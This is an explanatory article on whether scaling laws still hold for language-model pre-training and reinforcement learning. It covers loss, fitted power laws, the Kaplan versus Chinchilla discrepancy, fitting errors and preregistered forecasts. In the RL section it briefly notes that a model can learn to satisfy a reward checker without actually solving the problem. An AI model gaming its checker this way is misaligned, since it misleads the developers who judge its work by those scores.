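# Whether scaling laws still hold for pre-training and reinforcement learning in large language models

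## What the scaling laws say and what would refute them

A scaling law for large language models is a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to its size, the amount of text it was trained on and the compute used in training. Researchers train a series of small models, measure their performance, fit a curve to the results and extend it to sizes that nobody has trained yet. Developers then use the curve to plan a single very large run. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, counts scaling laws among the most critical empirical findings in deep learning and considers their core use to be deciding how to divide scarce compute between a bigger model and more data.

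The best-known scaling laws concern pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, developers have also used growing amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises on problems and receives rewards for good answers. People now ask whether scaling laws still hold for both stages, and the answer depends largely on which claim they mean.

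### Pre-training, loss and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. During pre-training, it assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in an enormous body of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next slightly more probable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, because the more probable a model makes the text, the fewer bits it takes to store. The model produced by pre-training, before any further training, is called the base model.

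Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token. Raschka (2026) explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model assigns these invented probabilities: 0.05 to "really" after "I", 0.20 to "like" after "I really", and 0.02 to "chocolate" after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 1.61 and 3.91. Their average, 2.84, is the loss, which researchers also call cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 and left the other two unchanged would have a loss of 2.61.

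To reach a loss of zero, a model would have to assign a probability of 1 to each token that actually comes next. No model can do this on real text, because the same preceding words can often continue in more than one way. Scaling cannot remove this part of the loss, which is called the irreducible loss and written E.

Different models split text into different tokens, so their losses per token are not directly comparable. Measuring loss in bits per byte avoids this problem. In the example, the loss on the three predicted tokens totals 12.3 bits and the tokens take up 22 bytes, counting spaces, so the loss is 0.56 bits per byte however the sentence is divided into tokens.

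Three quantities describe the scale of a training run: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the training compute C, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Computing the corrections afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, the estimate that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

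### Power laws, log-linear trends and sigmoids

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss (L) fell as a power of compute (C), with L proportional to about C^(−0.05). Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%, which is why a power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The line looks steep on many published charts only because of how their makers cropped the axes. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that halving the loss at this exponent takes twenty doublings of compute, a factor of about a million.

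A more careful version of the law adds the irreducible loss, E, as a floor. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form as a floor plus a power law, which in the notation used here is L = E + A·C^(−α), with A and α set by the fit. Only the part above the floor shrinks as compute grows. For example, if a loss of 3.0 included a floor of 1.5 and the exponent were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the total loss by about 5%.

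Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own answers to problems rather than on existing text. A checker marks each answer, for instance by comparing the final number in a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running tests on a program. Training then adjusts the parameters to make answers like the rewarded ones more likely. A long answer may yield only one mark, and Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction. Researchers usually track the average reward or the pass rate, which is the share of problems the model solves in one attempt.

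A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot follow the same kind of curve as loss indefinitely. Two shapes are common. A log-linear trend rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then faster, then levels off at a ceiling called its asymptote. The invented numbers below illustrate both alongside a power law with an exponent of 0.05.

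| Compute (relative) | Power law: loss | Log-linear trend: pass rate | Sigmoid with an 80% ceiling: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 64% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 88% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 1.89 | 112% (impossible) | 79% |

The log-linear trend and the sigmoid agree at every listed point over the first hundredfold increase and diverge only afterwards, so a developer whose data stop at 64% cannot tell from these points which one applies. Readers of OpenAI's o1 chart were in roughly the same position. The chart showed accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rising in a nearly straight line from about 33% to 66% over a hundredfold increase in RL compute. Ord takes that line to be the central part of a larger S-curve, which seems right, though nothing in the chart indicates where the ceiling is.

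### Three claims and how each could fail

People who say that scaling "works" or "has hit a wall" may be talking about loss, task scores or RL. Evidence against a claim about one of these may not count against claims about the others.

The first claim is that pre-training loss falls predictably as parameters (N), training tokens (D) and compute (C) grow. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law to each quantity, which applies only when the other two are not the bottleneck. To test the claim fairly, a researcher fits the curve on small runs and uses it to forecast the loss of a much larger run with the same recipe, the same kind of data and a sensible balance between parameters and tokens. The researcher then trains the larger model and measures its loss on text it has not seen. The claim fails for that recipe if the loss is above the forecast by more than the fit's margin of error and the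 gap persists or widens at the next size up. One bad run is weak evidence, since a software bug or a badly chosen learning rate also raises the loss. A loss well below the forecast also shows that the curve was wrong.

Some results that look like failures of the scaling laws are consistent with them. The laws imply that a model too large for its data will stop improving, and an exponent of 0.05 means that a large increase in compute yields only a small gain. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from the trend at the top of their range but noted that performance must level off before loss reaches zero. The Forethought essay points out that the compute curve in the Chinchilla study, DeepMind's later work on the same question, already bends slightly away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. This bend is evidence against a pure power law, but a power law with a floor, meaning a minimum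 loss above zero, would also produce it.

If researchers can raise E after each disappointing run, some version of the law will always fit and the claim can't be refuted. The test is meaningful only if they fix E, A and α before the large run begins. Even then, a failure would refute the law only for the experimental regime tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, because different regimes can have different slopes.

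The claim about task performance is that scores on exams, coding problems and similar tests rise predictably with training compute. Most people outside the field mean this when they talk about scaling. It is a stronger claim than the one about loss, because loss is an average over every token, and only a few of those tokens may decide whether a proof or a program works. A score can therefore jump or stall while the loss falls smoothly. Raschka also notes that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction and not success at solving tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well it still tracks perceived real-world performance.

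A researcher can test the claim by choosing the tasks and scoring rule in advance, fitting the scores of smaller models against compute, and forecasting the score of a larger one. A score outside the forecast's margin of error refutes the claim for those tasks. Tasks on which every model scores close to zero or full marks are useless for this test.

A stronger version of the claim holds that pre-training loss alone determines a model's score. Two models with the same loss and clearly different scores would refute that, and such pairs exist among finished models. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pre-training losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from RL. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov looked for the same effect in open-weight reasoning models, whose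 parameters anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Among models with equal base-model loss, the index still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Neither result is evidence against a scaling law for loss. The results also don't show that base models' scores are unpredictable, because the extra gains came largely from what developers did after pre-training.

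For RL, the claim is that reward or pass rate rises predictably as RL compute grows. Levelling off does not refute this if the fitted curve is a sigmoid, which already includes a ceiling. To test the claim, a team could fit a curve to the early part of a run, state the ceiling it predicts, and continue training. The prediction fails if the pass rate then stays far below that ceiling, collapses, or climbs well past it. It also fails if repeated runs of the same recipe end so far apart that no single curve could fit them all. A curve fitted on one set of problems, with one checker and one base model, may not hold if any of these changes. Because a model can learn to satisfy a checker without solving the problem, rising reward in training is weaker evidence than a rising pass rate on new problems with an independent check.

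### The growth of compute and the value of scaling

Even a scaling law that passed all of these tests would not determine how fast AI improves. Ord distinguishes the scaling laws from how much developers increase pre-training compute each year and how useful each tenfold increase is in practice. Writing nearly three years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, he thought the laws may well hold, with no kink in the curve. But he thought the yearly increase in pre-training compute for frontier models had dropped from more than tenfold to less than threefold. He also thought each tenfold increase had become less useful, possibly because developers had already trained on all the books and had only poorer text left to add.

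The scaling law can hold even while progress slows. Suppose loss follows the 0.05 power law exactly and starts at 3.00. A developer who multiplies compute by ten each year reaches 2.67 after one year and 2.38 after two. Then chips or money run short, and compute only triples each year. The next two models reach 2.26 and 2.14. The annual improvement has fallen from about 11% to about 5%, so a chart of loss against date bends visibly. But on a chart of loss against compute, with logarithmic axes, all five models lie on one straight line.

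Faster progress can likewise be mistaken for evidence that the scaling law holds. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, some seven times faster. This makes a continuing slump in pre-training unlikely, at least at OpenAI. It doesn't yet test the scaling law, because it tracks loss by release date rather than by training compute. Larger training runs on an unchanged scaling curve would make the loss fall faster, and so would a better training recipe at the same compute. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training FLOP, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

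The best score on the ECI, a benchmark index, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and RL. At the time, OpenAI's pre-training loss was still falling at its slower rate.

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, and the value of a tenfold increase in compute is a separate question. The Forethought essay puts the compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, an increase of about 70 times at each step. At an exponent of 0.05, each step would have cut the loss by 19%, and the essay describes each as a very perceptible leap. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the compute of GPT-4, which would cut the loss by 11%. By Ord's account, OpenAI was disappointed with it and soon withdrew it. Both outcomes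 could be consistent with a single unbroken law, because the law doesn't cover what people can do with a model at a given loss or what they will pay for it. Ord calls the laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling". He also allows that financial returns may grow much faster than the technical measures, in which case it could make sense for a developer to keep paying ten times as much for another 11% cut in loss.

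## How to fit a law for pre-training loss, and how fits go wrong

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve to small models and got an exponent of 0.05, which means that ten times the compute cuts loss by 11%. Other researchers have since fitted the same kind of curve to similar models and got quite different numbers. Most of the differences came from how the researchers counted parameters, trained the smallest models or ran the fitting software.

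### The fitting procedure

To fit a law, researchers first train a ladder of models, a series of increasing sizes that all use the same recipe. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling* (2024), which estimated over a thousand laws from 485 existing models, notes that the models in a fit typically need to belong to one family. It also found that including losses from partway through training makes a fit more accurate, and that several small models can be more useful than one large one.

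*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses a ladder of 16 models, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, each about 1.4 times the size of the one below. The team measured loss on 160 million held-out tokens at twelve compute budgets from about 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, each double the last. A complete set of runs used about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/3,800 of the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model whose size it chose with a scaling law.

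At each budget, the researchers plot loss against model size. Because C ≈ 6ND, a larger model trains on fewer tokens. Loss is high for very small models, which lack the capacity to learn from all their text, and for very large ones, which train on too little text to make full use of their capacity. It is lowest somewhere in between, so the curve is U-shaped. Researchers call it an IsoFLOP curve because every point on it uses the same compute, and its lowest point marks the compute-optimal model size for that budget.

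The next step is to fit a power law through the bottoms of the valleys, with the optimal N proportional to C^a. The optimal number of tokens then grows as C^(1−a). If a is 0.5, a developer with 100 times the compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. If a is 0.73, the model should be 29 times as large and trained on only 3.5 times as much text.

To forecast the loss as well as the best split, researchers need a formula for loss and a program that fits its constants to the measurements. The choice of formula matters because two formulas that fit the ladder's small models almost equally well can give very different forecasts for a model larger than any in the ladder.

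### Kaplan's law and Chinchilla's law

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens, drawn from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss fell as N^(−0.076) when only model size limited it, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. It fell as D^(−0.095) when only the amount of text limited it. They estimated a at 0.73. They concluded that developers should train very large models on relatively little text and stop well before the loss levels off.

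Developers largely followed this advice, making models larger without training them on more data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the study known as Chinchilla, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) looked at the split again with over 400 models, the largest of which had more than 16 billion parameters. They estimated it in three ways:

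- **Training curves.** They trained each model size for four different lengths and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute values. This gave a = 0.50.
- **IsoFLOP curves.** They fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each and fitted a parabola to find the bottom of the valley. This gave a = 0.49.
- **A formula for loss.** They fitted one equation to the final losses of all the runs and worked out the best split from its constants. This gave a = 0.46.

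All three estimates imply that model size and text should grow at roughly the same rate. The equation was

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. After substituting D = C/6N, the best split for a given budget is at the N where a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much from its size as it would lose from its shorter training. This gives a = β/(α + β), which is exactly 0.5 if α and β are equal.

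Hoffmann and colleagues found the five constants by minimising the Huber loss between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. Outliers affect this measure of error much less than they affect ordinary least squares. The minimisation can settle on a poor solution near its starting point, so they ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

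Here is what the formula gives for Gopher and Chinchilla, which used similar amounts of compute.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited size (A/N^α) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited text (B/D^β) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
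| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

More than four-fifths of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from its short training. Chinchilla is a quarter of the size, which raises its loss by 0.03, but it was trained on nearly five times as much text, which lowers the loss by 0.09. Only about 0.006 of the net improvement comes from Chinchilla's slightly larger compute budget. When DeepMind trained Chinchilla, the model did predict text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large public collection of text.

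Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer to train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because it is cheaper to run. This departure from the compute-optimal ratio is deliberate, so it is not evidence against the scaling law.

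### Why the two studies disagreed

For a thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 implies a model 155 times as large, while Chinchilla's exponent of 0.50 implies one 32 times as large. Since both teams trained the same type of network to predict text, at least one of the exponents had to be wrong.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it at the start of a run, a phase called warm-up, and then lower it gradually. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model. After 5 billion tokens, for example, the learning rate had barely begun to fall, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned for 5 billion tokens. On this account, the inflated losses for short runs biased the exponent. *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives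 a version of this explanation, attributing the bias to readings from early in training.

The explanation is plausible, but Hoffmann and colleagues had shown only that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, not that it changes the best split. Two teams tested this in 2024, and both found that the schedule hardly changes the split.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) started with how the two studies counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan's team left embeddings out of N because the trend then looked cleaner across models of different depths, while Hoffmann's team included them. The choice makes almost no difference for a large model, but in Pearce and Song's approximation, embeddings make up half of all parameters when the rest of the model has about 10 million.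 Leaving them out understates the size and training compute of small models, which changes the slope of the fitted line.

They first checked this without training any models. They assumed Chinchilla's formula was correct, used it to generate artificial training curves for 20 models covering Kaplan's range of sizes, left embedding parameters out of the count and fitted a power law. The exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78, depending on which estimate of Chinchilla's constants they used, although the formula that generated the data has an exponent near 0.5. They then trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule moved the exponent by only a few hundredths, and in the opposite direction to the one Hoffmann's team had suggested.

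Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's procedure and then corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs. Their figures for RefinedWeb, a collection of web text, are below.

| Change, added to those above it | Exponent a | Best tokens per parameter across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
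| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate to model size, without decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the count understated the compute by roughly 10% for the largest models and 90% for the smallest.

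Kaplan's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, regardless of model size. For the smallest models, that was at least as long as the entire optimal training run. These models needed extra tokens to finish the warm-up, so the optimal number of tokens looked too high at small compute budgets and then seemed to grow slowly as budgets rose. Porian and colleagues made the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

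Batch size is the number of tokens the model processes before each update. Kaplan's fixed batch of about half a million tokens allowed the small models only a few hundred updates at their best training length. Kaplan's team had noticed this, and their mathematical correction for batch size lowered the raw exponent from 0.88 to 0.73.

This also explains why two different accounts can both seem to succeed. Pearce and Song tried to explain 0.73, and how parameters were counted is nearly enough to do that. Explaining the raw 0.88, as Porian and colleagues tried to do, also requires the warm-up and the tuning. As a check, they kept their tuned settings but restored the old compute count and the long warm-up, and got 0.72. Their account covers more of the evidence, and they trained models of up to 901 million parameters, while Pearce and Song's training runs used fewer than 5 million. Both teams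 agree that the count was the largest single cause.

All these errors shrink as models grow. In a large model, the last layer takes a negligible share of the compute, and a warm-up of 1.6 billion tokens is a small part of training. The results were therefore wrong for the smallest models but roughly right for the largest. This pattern is especially harmful for extrapolation because it gives the fitted line the wrong slope.

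The right-hand column of the table shows that in the reproduction of Kaplan's procedure, the best number of tokens per parameter changed by a factor of almost 200 within a single ladder. Such a large change is possible, but it is a reason to look closely at the smallest models. The problem was not visible in the curve of best loss against compute, which was almost the same before any corrections as after all of them. Porian and colleagues found that two errors had nearly cancelled, because undertrained small models raised the measured loss while the incomplete count lowered the compute.

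A correct exponent doesn't mean the training recipe was good. The runs that reproduced Chinchilla's exponent of 0.50 used a constant learning rate, which gives a clearly higher loss than a decaying one, and the gap grows with scale.

### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

Chinchilla's conclusion about how to split compute between parameters and tokens has held up better than its formula. The estimate of a from the formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the other two estimates implied about 20, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

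The 80% interval around that estimate ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues calculated in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed it from a published chart. Each dot's position gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and set aside five with very little text per parameter, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of runs with similar compute. Then they fitted the same formula to the remaining 240.

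| | Published constants | Published constants, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss, Gopher | 1.99 | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| Predicted loss, Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |

Rounding caused part of the discrepancy. The paper gave β as 0.28, but comments in its source files had 0.2849. Because D is around 10^11, this difference changes the text term by about 13%. In the worked example, using 0.2849 instead of 0.28 lowers Gopher's predicted loss by 0.030, about half the predicted gap between the two models. Any forecast of a large run that uses the constants printed in the paper will have this error.

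The rest came from the fitting program stopping too soon. Such programs stop when further adjustments bring too little improvement. DeepMind's team had averaged the error over all the runs when they should have added it up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed this after Besiroglu and colleagues published their first version. The early stopping also explains the narrow intervals. The team had measured uncertainty by refitting the formula to many random samples of the data, and each time the program stopped before the constants had moved far from their starting values.

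Correcting the error gives an a of 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02, and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. All three methods then agree, which strengthens Chinchilla's main result. But the refit also cuts Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher from 0.057 to 0.026.

The individual constants are still uncertain. The estimate of B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, because a higher B with a higher β fits the data almost as well. The best model size is also hard to determine, because the predicted loss changes little around the minimum. At Chinchilla's compute, the unrounded published constants give a minimum predicted loss of 1.918 at about 41 billion parameters, and 1.921 at 70 billion. The difference of 0.003 is smaller than the error in reading a colour off a chart, and probably smaller than the effect of many minor choices in training. A developer who picks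 a size 70% too large therefore gets almost the same loss.

### How small errors grow in extrapolation

Artificial data are useful for studying fitting errors because the true curve is known. Weng includes a toy simulation in her discussion of why fitting is tricky in practice. In the separate, simpler calculation here, the refitted formula is the true curve and every model has the best size for its compute budget. The losses at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP are then 2.93, 2.55 and 2.31, and the loss at 10^24 FLOP is 1.96.

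Suppose a researcher sees only the three small runs and fits a power law with no floor through the smallest and largest. The exponent is 0.052, very close to Kaplan's, and the curve misses the middle run by only 0.04, which is easy to dismiss as noise. But at 10^24 FLOP the curve predicts a loss of 1.61, well below the floor of 1.82.

Suppose the researcher uses the right formula, with a floor, but the loss of the largest of the three runs is off by 0.01, perhaps because of a slightly poor learning rate. If the measured loss is too high, the estimated floor rises from 1.82 to 1.90 and the forecast for 10^24 FLOP rises from 1.96 to 2.01. If it is too low, the floor falls to 1.72 and the forecast to 1.91. The error in the forecast is five times the error in the measurement, and the error in the floor is eight to ten times as large. Adding runs to cover a wider range of compute would help, as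 would repeating the largest run.

The missing floor also explains most of a second disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla, over how fast loss falls with compute. Kaplan's exponent was 0.05, or 0.057 before the batch-size correction. Chinchilla's formula implies that the part of the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178, about three times as steep. Pearce and Song generated losses from Chinchilla's formula at Kaplan's model sizes, left out the embedding parameters and fitted a curve without a floor. The resulting exponent was 0.066 to 0.069, close to Kaplan's. They recommend that future studies count all parameters and always include a floor.

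The 11% rule therefore applies only to small models. In the refitted formula, going from 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP cuts the loss by 13%, and going from 10^20 to 10^21 cuts it by 10%. At Chinchilla's scale, the avoidable loss is only 0.16 out of a total of 1.97. Ten times the compute removes about a third of that 0.16, so the total falls by less than 3%. A developer who relied on Kaplan's curve at that scale would expect about four times the improvement and might wrongly conclude that scaling had stopped working.

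A simple check is to fit the lower and upper parts of the ladder separately. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the first, middle and last thirds of their best runs and got different lines, so they warned that their law might still overestimate the best size for large models. They left this curvature out of their main analysis. Porian and colleagues suggest another check, which is to treat a predictable loss trend as a sign of good settings, because a power law with a floor extrapolated well for their tuned models and poorly in their other experiments. This is sensible advice for engineers, but it lets anyone blame a missed forecast on poor tuning, so a fair test has to fix both the tuning procedure and the constants in advance.

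### Why loss might follow a power law

Hoffmann and colleagues justified the shape of their formula with standard results from statistics. For simple two-layer networks, theory suggests that the error from limited model size shrinks as N^(−1/2), and the error from limited training can shrink no faster than about D^(−1/2). These results support a formula with a floor plus two shrinking terms, but they don't explain the fitted exponents of 0.34 for N and 0.28 for D, which are well below one half.

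Other theories attribute the power law to the text. The quantization model of neural scaling treats knowledge as a large number of separate patterns, some common and most rare, which a model learns roughly in order of usefulness. If the frequency of the k-th most common pattern is proportional to k^(−1.34), a model with room for K patterns misses all the rarer ones, whose combined frequency shrinks as K^(−0.34). Each doubling of K then cuts the remaining error by 21%. The loss follows a power law because the pattern frequencies do, and because there are always rarer patterns left to learn.

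If the frequencies of patterns in text explain the exponent, we should be able to predict it from measurements of the text, before training a model. The blog post *scaling laws* describes work by Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) that does this for the data exponent. Such a prediction supports the explanation more strongly than a good fit after the fact. But researchers have observed scaling laws in models trained on data with no power-law structure, so the frequencies of patterns can't be the whole explanation.

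Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, attributes the cause to the network and its training. A model's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. Models need to represent many more features than that, so the features overlap, and Liu argues that the interference between them adds a loss proportional to 1/width. The layers mostly reduce error by averaging, which leaves a loss proportional to 1/depth. Training adds a third loss, inversely proportional to the cube root of training time.

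These claims can be compared with the fitted exponents. If a model's width and depth grow in proportion, its parameter count N grows as the cube of its width, so a loss proportional to 1/width is proportional to N^(−1/3). With a fixed batch size, training time is proportional to D, so the training part of the loss falls as D^(−1/3). The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives exponents of 0.35 for N and 0.37 for D, each with a standard error of 0.02, so both are within two standard errors of one third. The published β of 0.28 is more than two of those standard errors below one third. Theorists who tested their ideas against the published constants may therefore have used an incorrect exponent.

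The theories differ on where the trend would end. If the exponent comes from the text, it should change when developers change the mix of text, and the trend should weaken once the remaining patterns are too rare to appear often enough in the available data. If the exponent comes from the network, the trend should continue as long as width, depth and training time grow together, and flatten if one of them stops growing. Under either theory, the trend would not stop suddenly at a particular amount of compute. Chinchilla's formula treats repeated tokens as if they were new.

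The only definite limit is the floor, E. No one has measured it directly, and its value depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. For DeepMind's data, the floor is 1.69 with the unrounded published constants and 1.82 with the refit. At a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, the predicted losses are 1.77 and 1.86 respectively. The lower prediction is below the refit's floor, so a single run of that size, on the same text and with the same kind of model, could show which constants were wrong.

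## Testing a fitted law on a larger run

The real test of a fitted law is a forecast whose constants researchers fix before a larger run begins.

### What makes a test fair

The best learning rate changes with scale, so a recipe used for both small and large runs must include rules for adjusting its settings. Marin, an open project that publishes its training code and records, wrote such rules for a family of models called Delphi. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, one rule multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is a reference length of 2.5 billion tokens. For a run of 628 billion tokens, the factor is 0.19. Fixing the rules in advance stops a team from tuning the large run until it matches the forecast.

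The mix of training text has to stay the same too, including how often each text repeats. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a base model trained on 30 trillion tokens. The data included about 300 billion tokens of high-quality mathematics, each used 5.28 times on average. A small run with the same proportions would not get through all the mathematics once, so it could make that data look more useful than it is in the large run. Microsoft AI therefore shrank its data sources for the small runs to imitate the large run's repetition.

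The ratio of tokens to parameters also matters. Microsoft's model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters, called active parameters, for each token. The team tested most architecture changes at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter but trained the final model at about 860. A researcher who fits a law at one ratio and applies it to a larger run at another is extrapolating in both scale and ratio.

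The text used to measure loss must be new to the model. GitHub has many copies of popular benchmarks, often with solutions. Microsoft AI found that such leaks could make data meant to improve coding appear to improve obscure general knowledge. It now uses nearly 40 held-out sets, including code from Microsoft's private projects and worked solutions it commissioned. Magic, a coding-model company, tests on private code acquired from other start-ups and on recent research papers with few citations, according to its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It drops any document that shares a 96-character passage with its training data. It also converts the test papers to text with different software than it used for training, because a model can learn a converter's quirks.

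Finally, the forecaster has to state a margin of error and leave a large gap in compute between the fit and the run. Loss falls so slowly with compute that almost any forecast looks good over a small gap. At Chinchilla's scale, a forecast of no improvement from ten times the compute would still be within 3% of the actual loss, so it helps to compare the error with the size of the improvement.

### Forecasts by OpenAI, Meta and Marin

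OpenAI made the best-known early forecast. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on code from an internal codebase that was not in the training data. The actual loss was very close to the forecast. But OpenAI published the forecast only afterwards, in a chart that didn't give the size of the error, and reported compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

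*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used a fitted law to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. It trained small models with 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and extended the trend to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times the largest of those budgets. The extended trend gave a best size of 402 billion parameters, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion. Meta was applying the law more than testing it, since it didn't train models of other sizes with the same budget. Meta also forecast the model's loss on the correct answers to a set of school science questions, and used that to forecast its score. It reported that the final score was slightly better than predicted.

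Marin's Delphi forecast is easier to check, because the team registered it before the run and released the models, the data behind its charts and the code for rebuilding the training mix. The team forecast the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model trained with 10^23 FLOP, using 1/300 of that compute to make the forecast. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, loss falls from 2.42 to 2.03 as compute rises 300-fold to 10^23 FLOP, so an error of 0.2% would be about 1% of the improvement. Marin also repeated its larger runs with different random seeds, so the error can be compared with the variation between otherwise identical runs. Among the public cases, this is the strongest evidence that pre-training loss is predictable.

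Marin then tried the same thing with a mixture-of-experts model that had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 about a month before the run ended, and that the final loss was lower. A lower loss is better, but the difference still counts as an error in the forecast.

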